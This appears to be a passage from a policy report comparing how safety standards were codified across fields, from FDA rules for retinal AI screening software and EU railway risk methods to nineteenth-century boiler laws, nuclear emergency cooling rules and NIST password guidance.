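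The controls that came out of this review are now in the eCFR, the online edition of American federal regulations. The maker of any later device in the class must provide:

- software documentation, based on a hazard analysis, that describes the algorithm, the minimum specifications for the camera, the management of cybersecurity weaknesses, and the measures against component failures and operator errors;
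- clinical data on how often the device is right for people with and without the disease, under the expected conditions of use, with confidence intervals and an analysis of how results vary with the user and the camera;
- a training programme on taking and processing good images;
- tests of how that training affects users' performance;
- a protocol that describes how much technical change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness;
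- labelling that gives instructions, summarises the clinical results and the patients tested, and warns that the device only screens for the stated disease, does not treat it, and cannot replace follow-up care.

The list specifies which evidence a developer should collect but sets no minimum accuracy. The FDA decides whether the results are good enough, mainly by comparing the new device with its predicate. Under the controls, a developer who uses several images from one patient may not treat them as independent without a good reason. Innolitics' *PIB · Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Device* describes the class as prescription software that uses an adaptive algorithm to screen eye images for retinal diseases or conditions in general, although the FDA had reviewed a device for only one of them.

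Competitors used the route. RegDataLab's *PIB — Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Device Class II* lists clearances for AEYE-DS in 2022 and 2024 and for a version of EyeArt in 2023. The FDA's *IDx-DR v2.3* shows that IDx-DR's own maker also used the route to get an updated version cleared as substantially equivalent to devices already on the market. Each company still had to supply its own evidence, but none had to persuade the FDA that this kind of software belonged in class II, so a company may gain by letting a rival go first.

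The FDA published the official text, *Medical Devices; Ophthalmic Devices; Classification of the Retinal Diagnostic Software Device* (2022), in January 2022, nearly four years after the approval. The delay was similar for a class of machine-learning software that takes measurements from medical scans. The FDA (2026) published the classification order in June 2026 but says the classification had applied since February 2023. Devices in this newer class come with a "predetermined change control plan", in which the maker sets out how it may later modify the software, so the FDA can write a class around products that it expects to change.

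### Railways: three ways to show that a risk is acceptable

The European Union's common safety method for railways dates from 2009, and the current version is Regulation 402/2013. It applies when a railway company or manufacturer, called the proposer, plans a significant change to the railway. The proposer judges significance from factors such as how new and complex the change is and how bad a failure could be. It then lists the hazards, sets aside those whose risk is so small that further measures would be unreasonable, and shows that it has controlled the rest. It can use one of three methods for each hazard, and an independent assessment body checks the work but may not dictate which one.

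A proposer can follow a code of practice, a written set of rules that controls the hazard when correctly applied. The code must be relevant to the hazard in the system being assessed, and if it isn't widely recognised in the railway industry, the proposer must justify it to the assessment body. If the proposer complies with a code that meets these requirements, the risk counts as acceptable and nobody has to calculate it.

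A proposer can compare a new system with a reference system that has already proved acceptably safe in use and would still qualify for approval today. The two must have similar functions and interfaces and work in similar operating and environmental conditions. The proposer can then adopt the reference system's safety requirements for the same hazards. Where the new system differs, the proposer must show that it is at least as safe.

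Explicit risk estimation is used for hazards that neither of these methods covers. The proposer estimates, in numbers or words, how often an accident would happen and how serious it would be, then compares the result with a criterion from law or accepted practice. The EU set some of these criteria in a 2015 amendment. Designers of a technical system need not reduce a risk further if a failure that could directly kill many people occurs at most once in a billion operating hours. The limit is once in ten million hours for a failure that would typically affect very few people but could kill someone.

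One project can use all three. A manufacturer fitting new doors to a train might deal with fire in the door panels by following a European fire standard, and with doors opening at speed by copying the locks from a fleet that has run safely for years. If it also adds a camera system to detect trapped passengers, and no railway has used one before, it would have to estimate that risk from scratch. Only the new part of the design then needs the expensive analysis.

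### How the three procedures differ

| | FAA special conditions | FDA De Novo | EU railway method |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a rule | A novel feature, then repetition of the same condition | The first device of its kind, if controls can manage its risks | Nothing automatic; a significant change triggers an assessment |
| Who writes it | The FAA, often from a joint committee's draft | The FDA, drawing on the maker's request | Standards bodies and authorities write the codes; the proposer chooses the reference system |
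| Cases needed first | No fixed number; 68 in ten years for cybersecurity | One | One system proven in use, for a comparison |
| How to depart from it | Get an exemption or a finding of equivalent safety | Make a new De Novo request or seek full approval | Show at least equal safety, or use another method |

Whether regulators can write a number into a rule probably depends more on the nature of the hazard than on the number of approvals. The FDA had one case and fixed only the kinds of evidence, while the FAA had two decades of radio-field conditions and fixed the field strengths. But after 68 special conditions on cybersecurity, the FAA still proposed only that applicants identify, assess and mitigate the security risks. Engineers can set a field strength by surveying the world's transmitters and adding a margin, but attackers look for whatever weakness a design still has.

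The procedures also differ in how well they guard against a gradual decline in safety. If each applicant only has to match an earlier product, small losses that each look acceptable could add up. Railway law limits this by requiring that the reference system would still be approved today. An American device maker can choose a much older predicate, sometimes one sold before May 1976. For retinal software, the special controls require makers to give the FDA current clinical data on each new product, but they set no minimum accuracy.

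## How long did codification take, and did it need a disaster?

The FDA set its controls for retinal software when it approved the first product, while the FAA took 21 years to get from its first special condition on radio fields to a general rule. The range was wider for steam boilers. France regulated high-pressure boilers within about three years of their arrival in Paris, before any had exploded in the country. The United States went about a century without general rules for factory boilers, despite thousands of explosions. Disasters sped up some rules but did not ensure that the rules were good. After a steamboat explosion killed more than 150 people, Congress passed a law in 1838 that gave inspectors no criteria and had no measurable effect.

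### France: rules before accidents

James Watt's steam engines ran at low pressure, and their boilers rarely burst. After Watt's patent expired in 1800, other engineers built high-pressure engines, which got more power from less coal but put far more strain on the boiler.

In 1823 the French interior minister heard about explosions in Britain and the United States and banned high-pressure engines near homes, which in practice meant banning them from cities. Factory owners protested, and the government asked the Academy of Sciences for a compromise. According to Fressoz's *The Political Economy of Safety Standards*, a commission that included the mathematician Laplace and the physicist Ampère proposed a safety valve that workers could not reach and two plates of an alloy that would melt if the boiler got too hot. A mining engineer in each département checked every boiler and inspected it once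 a year.

In 1828 an official circular added a formula for the thickness of the metal:

t = 0.018 × d × (n − 1) + 3

Here t is the minimum thickness in millimetres, d the diameter in centimetres and n the working pressure in atmospheres. A boiler one metre across working at five atmospheres needed walls at least 0.018 × 100 × 4 + 3 = 10.2 millimetres thick. Fressoz knows of no earlier equation that legally fixed the shape of a technical object. The French safety factor was ten, twice what a leading British association later recommended, because the mining engineers wanted boilers to stay strong through years of wear.

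France could act early because it had only about 200 steam engines. Britain already had thousands when Parliament considered a rule in 1817. Applying the rule to all of them would have been impractical, and exempting them would have given their owners an unfair advantage over newcomers. French officials also had great faith in applied mathematics, and the Revolution had abolished the trade associations that might have set their own standards.

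The academicians had little practical experience, however, and some of their ideas worked badly. An industrial society in Mulhouse refused to apply the rules strictly because nobody could check whether a safety valve kept under lock had stuck. According to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*, American experimenters later found that steam pressure could force some of the ingredients out of the alloy in the plates, which made it less reliable. A French manual of 1830 criticized the rules more broadly, because compliance gave owners legal protection although most accidents came from poor maintenance.

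French industrialists blamed the thickness rule for holding the country back. But when the government asked boiler makers in 1860 why British boilers were 30 to 40 percent cheaper, they pointed to the cost of coal and metal and to Britain's larger, better equipped workshops. Fressoz thinks the rule may even have encouraged one important invention, the water-tube boiler, which heats water in many narrow tubes. Under the rule's formula, at ten atmospheres, a shell 1.5 metres across had to be 27 millimetres thick, while a tube 10 centimetres across needed less than 5 millimetres.

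In 1865 the government dropped the thickness rule and the annual inspection by mining engineers. It kept the requirements for a second safety valve and a water gauge, which most British boilers had anyway.

### Britain: inspectors without rules

British factory owners told parliamentary inquiries that rules would soon be out of date and that no sensible owner wanted an explosion. Parliament did not regulate boilers on land. Some workers put bricks on the safety valves to raise the pressure, and one factory inspector knew of a 12-year-old boy who had been in sole charge of boilers beneath four storeys of workers. In *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain*, Bartrip counts 28 recorded deaths in the 1820s, 209 in the 1840s and 710 in the 1860s. The early records miss many accidents, but between about 1840 and 1869 deaths grew faster than the horsepower of the country's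 fixed engines.

In 1855 the engineer William Fairbairn and a group of Manchester manufacturers founded an association to inspect members' boilers. Fairbairn said one purpose was to remove "any pretence for Government inspection". Insurance companies soon took most of the business. One charged 17 shillings a year to inspect a boiler and only 3 to insure it. According to Fressoz, the insurers made five visits a year and looked inside the boiler on one of them, while the French mining engineers came once a year and looked only at the outside.

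In the 1860s, France and Britain both had about six explosions a year for every 10,000 boilers, but insured British boilers had only about two. Fressoz credits the insurers with the fall in Britain's national rate after 1870. Bartrip is less sure, because around the same time makers switched from wrought iron to stronger mild steel and improved their riveting, doctors saved more of the injured, and an 1880 law made employers liable for more accidents. Witnesses also told Parliament that the owners who paid for inspection were the careful ones, so their care probably explains part of the gap between insured and uninsured boilers.

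Private inspectors who found a dangerous boiler could only refuse to renew its insurance policy, and some owners went on using boilers that an insurer had rejected. In 1870 fewer than 20,000 of Britain's boilers, at most a fifth, had an independent inspector. The inspection companies had opposed an 1869 bill for compulsory inspection, which failed without a debate. A parliamentary committee, whose chairman also sat on the committee of the Manchester association, then rejected compulsory inspection too.

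The law Parliament finally passed in 1882 required notice of explosions and allowed officials to investigate them, but it set no standard for boilers. Deaths had already peaked by then. Fressoz dates the first British regulations for factory boilers to 1902.

By the 1880s, France had abandoned most of its rules and Britain had adopted almost none. Fressoz gives yearly figures for 1882 to 1892, shown here from the safest country to the most dangerous:

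| Country | Explosions per 10,000 boilers | Deaths per 10,000 boilers |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| United Kingdom | 4.9 | 2.4 |
| France | 4.8 | 4.7 |
| United States | 20 | 29 |

French and British boilers exploded at nearly the same rate, though French explosions killed twice as many people. American boilers were about four times as likely to explode. The United States had no safety standards for boilers on land, and its main boiler insurer, founded in 1867, had too few customers to make much difference. Fressoz also points out that many American boilers were poor machines in remote sawmills, so policy does not explain the whole gap.

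### American steamboats: one empty law and one that worked

The United States did regulate boilers on passenger steamboats. Robert Fulton started the first commercially successful steamboat service in 1807, and the first deadly explosion followed in 1816. In 1824 the *Aetna* blew up in New York harbour. Members of Congress discussed banning high-pressure engines, but they knew almost nothing about boilers and dropped the matter.

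Another explosion killed perhaps 60 people at Memphis in 1830. The Treasury then paid the Franklin Institute, a society of scientists and craftsmen in Philadelphia, to find out why boilers burst. Its experimenters watched steam form in a glass boiler, measured the strength of hot metal and blew up boilers in an abandoned quarry. They found that pouring water into an overheated boiler lowered the pressure, although many engineers had thought it produced a sudden burst of steam. They also showed that a slow build-up of pressure could be as deadly as a sudden one. In reports of 1836 and 1837, the institute recommended inspections, minimum standards for safety equipment and penalties.

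Congress did nothing until April 1838, when the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati. The Act it passed that year required an inspection every six months but did not specify what inspectors should look for. Inspectors' only pay for the job was the five dollars that boat owners paid them per visit. The law also treated an explosion as evidence of the owner's negligence, but few victims sued, partly because many owners had too little money to pay damages.

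A second Act, in 1852, was much more specific. Inspectors had to test each boiler once a year by filling it with water and raising the pressure to one and a half times its working pressure, which could not exceed 110 pounds per square inch. The law required a locked safety valve, an adequate water supply and iron plates stamped with their quality. Inspectors also licensed engineers and pilots, and the government now paid for the inspections.

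Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, estimated how far people travelled on the western rivers each year and compared this with the number of explosions. The 1838 law made no detectable difference, but from 1853 to 1860 the explosion rate averaged about 63 percent below the earlier trend. That estimate rests on only eight years of data, and better pumps and gauges were spreading around the same time. However, the effect disappeared when the economists moved the supposed date of the change to 1848 or 1850, which supports their view that the 1852 law contributed to the drop.

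Langlois and colleagues also found that explosions had already fallen from about 45 per billion person-miles in the late 1820s to about 8 in the five years up to 1852. They think the likely causes were better technology, from both craftsmen and researchers, and changes in how owners organised and ran their boats. But the public saw total deaths, which stayed high because travel had grown enormously. *Steamboat Act of 1852* puts the toll at more than 700 in the eight months before the law. The economists' figures imply about 240 deaths on the western rivers in the whole of 1852, so the larger number must include other waters or be too high.

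### Did explosions continue because the science lagged?

In the early 1990s, the software safety specialist Nancy Leveson used this history to warn programmers in her paper *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software*, which IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* republished in 2021. Leveson argues that engines improved faster than boilers and that engineers did not properly understand how boilers generated steam until well after 1850. They added safety valves and metal plugs that melted when the boiler overheated, but explosions kept increasing. The designers had also assumed that operators would be careful and competent, but many had little training and good financial reasons to override the safety devices.

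Leveson saw the same pattern in software. Aircraft makers had several teams write the same program separately and let the computers take a majority vote. Majority voting works for hardware parts that wear out at random. With software, it depends on the teams making different mistakes, and experiments had cast doubt on that, so a standard requiring the method would have rested on an unproven assumption. Leveson warned that poorly written standards could have no effect or even increase risk, and that manufacturers might feel no duty to do more than the standard required. She preferred standards that set general criteria for an acceptable method and let competent engineers choose one.

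The boiler evidence supports only part of this argument. The French rules of 1823 show what happens when experts regulate a device they don't understand well. But American steamboats became much safer per mile while the theory was still poor, and by 1838 Congress had the Franklin Institute's results and made little use of them. One reason may be that few people had read them. The institute's main report had a separate print run of only 500 copies, whereas a government report of 1849 that reproduced long extracts had a print run of 10,000. Leveson also says that Britain enforced high standards late in the century, but Bartrip's account suggests that insurers did most of the enforcement, and only for owners who chose to pay.

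### The Brockton explosion and the ASME code

Lack of knowledge is an even weaker explanation for the delay in codifying safety rules for American factory boilers. By Leveson's figures, boiler explosions killed 14 people in Britain in 1905 and 383 in the United States. Methods for making boilers safer existed, but no American state had required all its factories to use them.

That changed after 20 March 1905, when an old boiler exploded at the R.B. Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, where more than 400 people worked. The factory was using it while servicing its newer boiler. The City of Brockton's *The Grover Disaster* (2018) describes how the roof and four floors collapsed, trapping the survivors under timber and machinery. Burning coals and broken gas pipes then started fires. The explosion killed 58 people and injured 117, according to *140 Years and Counting*, a history from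 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME).

J.F. Ahern's *History of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers Boiler and Pressure Vessel* (2015) reports that a manager at the Hartford boiler insurance company found no sign of carelessness and blamed "a defect that was impossible to discover". If the manager was right, more inspections would not have prevented the explosion, but rules about how to build boilers might have.

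After another shoe factory explosion, at Lynn in 1906, the governor of Massachusetts called for action. Manufacturers objected to "needless government interference", but the state passed a law in 1907, and in 1908 a five-man board published its first rules, which filled only three pages. ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam* records that one rule limited cast-iron boilers to 25 pounds per square inch. Ohio began drafting its own law in 1911.

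A manufacturer that sold boilers in several states might now have to meet a different law in each. ASME's president, who also ran a boiler company, proposed a common code in 1911. ASME chose a former member of the Massachusetts board to chair the committee, and manufacturers, users and government agencies took part. The society published the 1914 edition of its code in 1915, and says it was 114 pages long. Most American states later wrote the code into law, according to ASME's history.

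One state adopted rules three years after the disaster, and a national consensus standard followed seven years later. The explosion gave politicians a reason to overrule the manufacturers, who then had a reason to want a standard once the first state law passed.

### Flying qualities: 25 years without a single disaster

Aircraft designers had a different problem, because for a long time nobody knew what to require. Pilots could say that one aircraft handled well and another was tiring or dangerous, but designers could not build to those descriptions. The historian and engineer Walter Vincenti studied how, between 1918 and 1943, Americans turned such opinions into measurable requirements.

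A British mathematician had worked out the equations of aircraft stability by 1904, but designers could not use them to determine how much stability a pilot wanted. Invention & Technology's *How Did It Become Obvious That An Airplane Should Be Inherently Stable?* compares an aircraft to an unstable vehicle that an average child can ride by making constant small corrections, the bicycle.

Vincenti identified seven elements in the process, which *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* sets out and *Epistemology In Engineering Learning* (2013) summarises:

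1. Engineers and pilots became familiar with aircraft and recognised that there was a problem.
2. Engineers identified the basic variables and developed concepts and criteria for analysing them.
3. They developed instruments and piloting techniques for taking measurements in flight.
4. Pilots gradually formed more precise opinions about what they liked.
5. Engineers combined these partial results into a practical research scheme.
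6. They measured the relevant characteristics of a range of aircraft.
7. They compared the measurements with pilots' opinions and wrote general specifications.

These elements overlapped and influenced one another, and the fourth alone took decades.

In the 1930s Edward Warner, an engineer advising the Douglas company on a new airliner, wrote a first American list of requirements. He asked the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), the government's aviation research body, to test an aircraft against it. According to *Journey in Aeronautical Research*, a memoir by an engineer who later joined the group, the test showed that several requirements were wrong. NACA then began a larger programme under Robert Gilruth. The team fitted aircraft with instruments that recorded the position of the controls, the force on them and the aircraft's motion. A test pilot flew a fixed set of manoeuvres,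 and the engineers compared the recordings with pilots' opinions of the aircraft. By 1941 they had tested 16 aircraft, from light aeroplanes to a bomber with a 150-foot wingspan.

One result was a limit on how hard a pilot should have to pull to make a tight turn. Engineers measure the tightness of a turn in g, multiples of the normal force of gravity. If the stick is too heavy, the pilot tires, and if it is too light, the pilot can overload the wings by accident. Gilruth's *Requirements for Satisfactory Flying Qualities of Airplanes* set a maximum of 6 pounds of pull per g for fighters and 50 for transports and heavy bombers. It also required that a pilot have to pull steadily with at least 30 pounds of force to reach the greatest load the structure was designed to bear. A fighter designed for 9 g is at 1 g in level flight, so those 30 pounds are spread over 8 g, which gives a minimum of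 nearly 4 pounds per g. Its designer therefore had a target of about 4 to 6 pounds per g.

The tests also got rid of a requirement that had seemed sensible. After a disturbance, an aircraft tends to rise and fall slowly as its speed changes. Many engineers in the 1930s thought this motion should die away by itself. Gilruth found that whether it did had no bearing on how well pilots could fly, because the motion was so slow that they corrected it as a matter of course. If NACA had written its standard from theory ten years earlier, it might well have made designers work on damping this motion needlessly.

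Gilruth gave the reasons for each requirement and expected further revisions. He declined to set a firm limit on friction in the controls because the data could not yet support one. Poor handling had caused many crashes in the meantime, but no single crash prompted the work. NACA could test so many types of aircraft mainly because the army lent them.

### Box-girder bridges: interim rules in three years

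The fastest case of codification after a disaster involved steel box-girder bridges. A box girder is a hollow beam made of thin plates with stiffening ribs. It is light and strong, but the plates can buckle. In June 1970, part of a box-girder bridge at Milford Haven in Wales collapsed during construction and killed four workers. In October, a span of the West Gate Bridge in Melbourne, designed by the same British firm, fell and killed 35. Another bridge collapsed at Koblenz in West Germany in November 1971.

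The existing British standard for steel bridges gave designers little help with wide, thin plates of this kind. The British government appointed a committee under the physicist Alec Merrison, which produced criteria in 1971 for checking bridges already standing or under construction. In 1973 it published its Interim Design and Workmanship Rules. These covered both the calculations and how flat and straight the finished plates had to be, since a small dent or bend can make a plate buckle much sooner. Many engineers found the rules laborious. The permanent standard, BS 5400 Part 3, came out in 1982, after several more years of tests on model girders.

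The committee could move quickly because engineers already had a theory of buckling and mainly had to adapt it to the imperfections of real bridges. Public authorities also paid for most large bridges, so they could insist on the new rules without a new law. Calling the rules "interim" probably helped too, since the committee could err on the side of caution and leave refinements for later.

### The dates side by side

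| Field | First use | First individual reviews | Trigger | First general standard | Years from first use | Years from first reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boilers, France | About 1820 | 1823 | Neighbours' fears and explosions abroad | 1823 | 3 | 0 |
| Factory boilers, Britain | About 1800 | 1855, by a private association | Repeated explosions | 1902 | About 100 | 47 |
| Steamboat boilers, US | 1807 | 1838, under federal law | A series of explosions | 1852 | 45 | 14 |
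| Factory boilers, US | Soon after 1800 | About 1867, by an insurer | Brockton, 1905 | 1908 in Massachusetts, 1915 nationally | Over 100 | 41 to the state rules, 48 to the code |
| Aircraft flying qualities, US | 1903 | About 1918 | No single event | 1943 | 40 | 25 |
| Steel box-girder bridges, Britain | 1948, in Germany | 1971, by official order | Collapses in 1970 and 1971 | 1973 interim, 1982 permanent | 25 to the interim rules, 34 to the standard | 2 and 11 |
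| Power reactors, US | 1950s | 1950s | Workload and unpredictable licensing | 1971 | About 15 | About 15 |
| Aircraft electronics in radio fields, US | Late 1970s | 1986 | Repeated special conditions | 2007 | Nearly 30 | 21 |
| Long flights by twin-engine aircraft, US | 1977 | 1977 | Growth in traffic | 2007, after guidance in 1985 | 30 | 30 |
| Retinal AI software, US | 2018 | 2018 | First approval | 2018 | 0 | 0 |

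In about half of these fields, no disaster prompted the standard. Where one did, the rules came within a few years if engineers already knew roughly what to require. But hundreds of British boiler explosions did not produce a technical rule, because owners and insurers opposed one and no government department wanted the job. Disasters can also push regulators away from detailed rules, as the Piper Alpha oil platform fire and the Grenfell Tower fire did in Britain.

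These ten cases are a poor basis for an average. Most are in the table because they ended in a well-known standard, which leaves out technologies that were abandoned before anyone codified them and fields that have not yet been codified, such as aircraft cybersecurity. The histories may also be flattering. Ferguson (1987), in *Risk and the American Engineering Profession*, knew of only one historical study of codes and standards that was critical and not "promotional or ceremonial". Several of the dates for the American boiler code come from the society that publishes it, and its pages and other accounts give different dates for the Massachusetts law.

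Changing which event counts as the first can change an interval by decades. Counting the 1838 steamboat Act as a standard would cut the steamboat interval from 45 years to 31. The table dates box girders from a bridge built in Cologne in 1948, but trains were already running through the hollow iron beams of the Britannia Bridge in Wales in 1850. William Fairbairn, who later founded the Manchester boiler association, had tested models of those beams for buckling.

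## When did a standard freeze immature practice?

A standard adopted early can stay in force after researchers have improved on the knowledge behind it, as the French boiler formula did. It freezes immature practice if complying with it also draws effort away from better methods. This excludes old rules that are still right and outdated rules that companies can ignore with little consequence.

People who oppose early standards often cite American nuclear rules and password policies. Both did freeze immature practice, but the harm was different in each.

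### The emergency cooling rule of 1974

A reactor needs emergency cooling after a pipe break even if it has shut down, because radioactive material in the fuel keeps decaying and producing heat. According to the NRC's official history, the AEC long relied on the containment building as the last line of defence. In 1967 a task force led by the reactor safety expert William Ergen concluded that a molten core could breach the building. Preventing a large release of radiation therefore depended heavily on emergency cooling, which engineers had hardly tested.

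In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho electrically heated a small simulated reactor core, let its water escape through a break and injected emergency coolant. Steam pressure blocked the coolant, and about 90 percent of it ran out through the break without reaching the core. The core was only 9 inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor, and the apparatus differed from a real plant in other ways. But nobody had expected the result, so it cast doubt on the calculations that companies used to show their plants were safe.

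The AEC tried to keep the tests quiet, and even withheld them from the congressional committee that oversaw it. In June 1971 it issued interim criteria for emergency cooling. The Union of Concerned Scientists called the criteria "operationally vague and meaningless", and some scientists at the AEC's laboratories shared these doubts. The AEC then opened a public hearing on a permanent rule, which ran from 27 January 1972 to 25 July 1973, according to a history of the agency in the archive of the advocacy group ICAAD.

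The Atomic Energy Commission's *Concluding Statement of Position of the Regulatory Staff* (1973) reports that by April 1973 the hearing had lasted 122 days and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript. A coalition of opponents had questioned other parties' witnesses for over 50 of those days. The staff called experts from two outside laboratories, some of whom at first disagreed with parts of its position. It also made available two of its own members who largely rejected that position. But the AEC and the hearing board ruled out any discussion of what might cause a loss of coolant or how likely one was. Participants had to assume that the accident had happened and ask whether the emergency system could control it.

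The final rule, which the AEC issued in January 1974, set these limits:

- The fuel's metal cladding may not get hotter than 2,200°F (1,204°C). The interim limit was 2,300°F, but experiments on how zirconium turns brittle persuaded the staff to lower it.
- Oxidation may not consume more than 17 percent of the cladding's thickness at any point.
- The reaction between cladding and steam may not produce more than 1 percent of the hydrogen that would form if all the cladding reacted.
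- The core must keep a shape that water can cool, and the plant must be able to remove heat for as long as necessary.

Companies could not test a working power plant by breaking a main pipe, so they had to show by calculation that they met the limits. An annex, Appendix K, prescribed much of the calculation. For example, companies had to assume that the reactor had been running at 1.02 times its licensed power. Many of its other assumptions were chosen to make the result worse than engineers expected, to allow for uncertainty.

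### What the research showed

By 1985 the NRC's staff wanted to relax the rule on emergency core cooling systems (ECCS). In *Proposed Revision to the ECCS Rule and Draft Regulatory Guide*, Minners reviewed and generally supported their draft paper to the commissioners. According to the draft, the NRC had spent over $700 million on the subject since 1974, and total spending, including by industry and foreign laboratories, was over $1.5 billion. Much of the best evidence came from the Loss of Fluid Test facility in Idaho, a small working reactor in which researchers staged real losses of coolant. Temperatures there were more than 600°F (about 330°C) lower than the prescribed method predicted.

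Several of the method's assumptions turned out to be wrong:

| Assumption in Appendix K | Later finding |
|---|---|
| Decaying fuel gives off heat at a prescribed rate | The rate was over 20 percent too high for the first phase of the accident |
| Water cannot rewet the fuel rods during the first phase | Rods in the Idaho reactor did rewet after heating up |
| Swollen cladding obstructs the water and may reduce cooling | Blockages did not worsen cooling while the core refilled |
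| A formula by Dougall and Rohsenow is acceptable for estimating how fast hot rods lose heat | It overestimated cooling under some conditions |

The first three errors exaggerated the danger, while the fourth understated it. The alarming result from the Idaho apparatus had also been misleading. Researchers traced it to the apparatus's tiny size and the timing of the injected water.

The NRC had proposed a first revision in December 1978. The accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, happened the following March, and the staff put the work aside until July 1981. The revision was delayed further because many commenters remembered the hearing and, though they wanted the rule changed, would not support a revision that required another long one. In 1983 the staff adopted a workaround that let General Electric and others use more realistic models, as long as they could still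 show compliance with Appendix K.

The permanent change appeared in the Federal Register (1988) that September. A company could now calculate realistically what would happen in an accident, compare its model with experiments and estimate the uncertainty. It had to show a high probability of staying within the limits, and the NRC had already accepted the 95th percentile as high enough. The limits did not change, and companies could keep using Appendix K indefinitely.

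### Did the frozen method cost safety, money or learning?

The clearest cost was money. The 2,200°F limit applied to the calculated temperature, so a plant whose calculated temperature reached the limit could not raise its power, even if the real temperature would have been hundreds of degrees lower. The NRC estimated that a 5 percent increase in power would be worth between $18 million and $127 million per plant. Westinghouse, which had built 47 of the operating plants, reported that the calculation restricted most of them. The estimated value is uncertain, though, and Minners called the assumption of a 5 percent increase "unsupported".

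Research continued under Appendix K, and the rule may even have encouraged it by showing companies what better knowledge would be worth. But the rule prevented many of the results from being used in licensing. For example, it specifically barred some of the new data on how a core cools as it slowly refills.

For large pipe breaks, the method probably did little harm to safety, because most of its errors were on the cautious side. But it restricted how operators could distribute power within the core, which made it harder to reduce the radiation that embrittles the reactor vessel. The NRC also argued that unnecessary margins used up resources that could improve safety elsewhere.

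Three Mile Island suggests a greater harm. The accident began with minor equipment failures and became serious because the operators shut off the emergency cooling. An engineer at the company that supplied the reactor had warned of this mistake 13 months earlier, after a similar incident at another plant, but nobody passed on new instructions. A presidential commission led by the mathematician John Kemeny found that regulators and industry had developed a "preoccupation" with large breaks and believed that if they could control those, they need not worry about lesser accidents. The commission also thought that the volume of regulations had led companies to equate compliance with safety.

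The cooling rule isn't solely to blame for this. The AEC had worried about large breaks since the 1960s, and the commission also criticised the operators' training, the control room and the whole body of regulation. But the AEC had spent a year and a half on a hearing that excluded the causes and likelihood of accidents, and then prescribed an elaborate calculation for the cases it had assumed. Engineers spent their time on the accident the rule described and paid too little attention to a smaller, more probable one.

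### Criteria for one kind of reactor

The General Design Criteria of 1971 applied only to water-cooled plants, so a company with a reactor cooled by gas, liquid metal or molten salt had to persuade the AEC that the company's own criteria were sufficient. The company also had to go through the rest of the regulations and explain which did not fit. The cooling rule, for instance, covered only water-cooled reactors with uranium oxide pellets in Zircaloy tubes. Its 2,200°F limit therefore did not apply to a helium-cooled reactor, whose developer had no agreed limit to design to.

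Such details could constrain even water-cooled designs. In 1987 three commenters asked the NRC to let companies use other zirconium alloys for the cladding. The NRC replied the next year that this needed a separate rulemaking.

In 2018 the NRC published a guide that adapted the criteria to other reactors, with separate versions for sodium-cooled and gas-cooled designs. For gas-cooled reactors, it replaced the leak-tight building with a "functional containment", a series of barriers that can start with the coating on each fuel particle. The guide gave developers a better starting point, but each still had to justify its own criteria.

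Congress had wanted more than guidance, and a 2019 law required the NRC to write a licensing framework that did not depend on the type of reactor. Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026) reported that the NRC issued the framework, called Part 53, more than a year before the law's deadline at the end of 2027. It took effect on 29 April 2026, according to the abstract published by the NRC (2026). ExchangeMonitor's *NRC ready to roll out new fast-track licensing for emerging nuclear technology* (2026) describes it as the first new set of regulations for approving reactors since 1989.

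Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) calls Part 53 less prescriptive than the older rules, which remain available. Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026) says many of today's advanced designs "do not fit neatly" into the older rules. Developers of these designs had therefore waited 55 years for a framework written for such designs.

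Utilities had already chosen water-cooled plants in large numbers by 1971, and the AEC codified what it knew, so we can't conclude that its criteria kept other reactors off the American market. The criteria also did not become false, so they froze practice only in a weaker sense. They gave designers of water-cooled plants settled answers, while designers of other reactors had to argue for theirs. That advantage grew with every guide the agency added for water-cooled plants.

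### Password rules

The third case is from security, where the danger is an attacker who adapts rather than an accident. In 2004 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government agency, published guidance on electronic identity that encouraged passwords mixing capitals, numbers and symbols. The guidance became known for advising people to change their passwords regularly.

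The guidance measured a password's strength in bits, each of which doubles the number of guesses an attacker needs. It gave a user-chosen eight-character password 18 bits, and up to 6 more if a rule required capitals and non-letters. By this measure, the full 6 bits meant an attacker would need 2⁶ = 64 times as many guesses. But many people meet such a rule by capitalising the first letter and putting a "1" or "!" at the end, and attackers know to try those passwords first. Forced changes have a similar weakness, since someone who must replace "Summer1!" may well choose "Summer2!".

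Bill Burr, who wrote the advice, told the *Wall Street Journal* in 2017 that he regretted much of it. He had found little data on real passwords and had relied heavily on a paper from the 1980s. NIST now cites better evidence from a 2011 study, in which Saranga Komanduri and colleagues had about 5,000 people create passwords under different policies. Passwords of at least 16 characters with no other requirement were harder to predict than eight-character ones with a full mixture of symbols, and people found them easier to use.

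By then the old advice was widespread in audit checklists. Rolling Thunder Security, a website on security practice, reports that most institutional policies cite NIST's text or borrow its language, including standards for payment cards and guidance for American health data. Regular password changes were already customary before NIST recommended them, but NIST's authority made the custom harder to challenge, and companies that knew better still had to satisfy their auditors.

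NIST reversed its position in 2017, writing that services "should not" impose these rules. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Lefkovitz and colleagues, 2025) strengthened this to "shall not" and requires a change only when there is evidence that the password has been compromised. It also raised the minimum length from 8 characters to 15 where a password is the only protection. NIST took 13 years to withdraw the advice and 21 to forbid the practice. The payment card standard has changed more slowly. Its 2024 version still requires a company that relies on passwords alone to change them every 90 days, unless it continuously assesses the security of its accounts.

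### The case for a crude rule

A defender of early rules would say regulators can't wait for mature knowledge when companies are already building. In 1971 the United States had 11 nuclear plants running and many more on order, and nobody could predict reliably what would happen if a large pipe broke. Without a prescribed method, each company would have defended its own model to reviewers who had no good way to check it. A crude but cautious rule at least set a minimum for everyone and left room for error. When the NRC relaxed the cooling rule, it wrote that the old margins had "served the public well in 1974 when there was great uncertainty". One commenter still saw nothing wrong with large margins and thought the NRC had no right to cut them just to save money.

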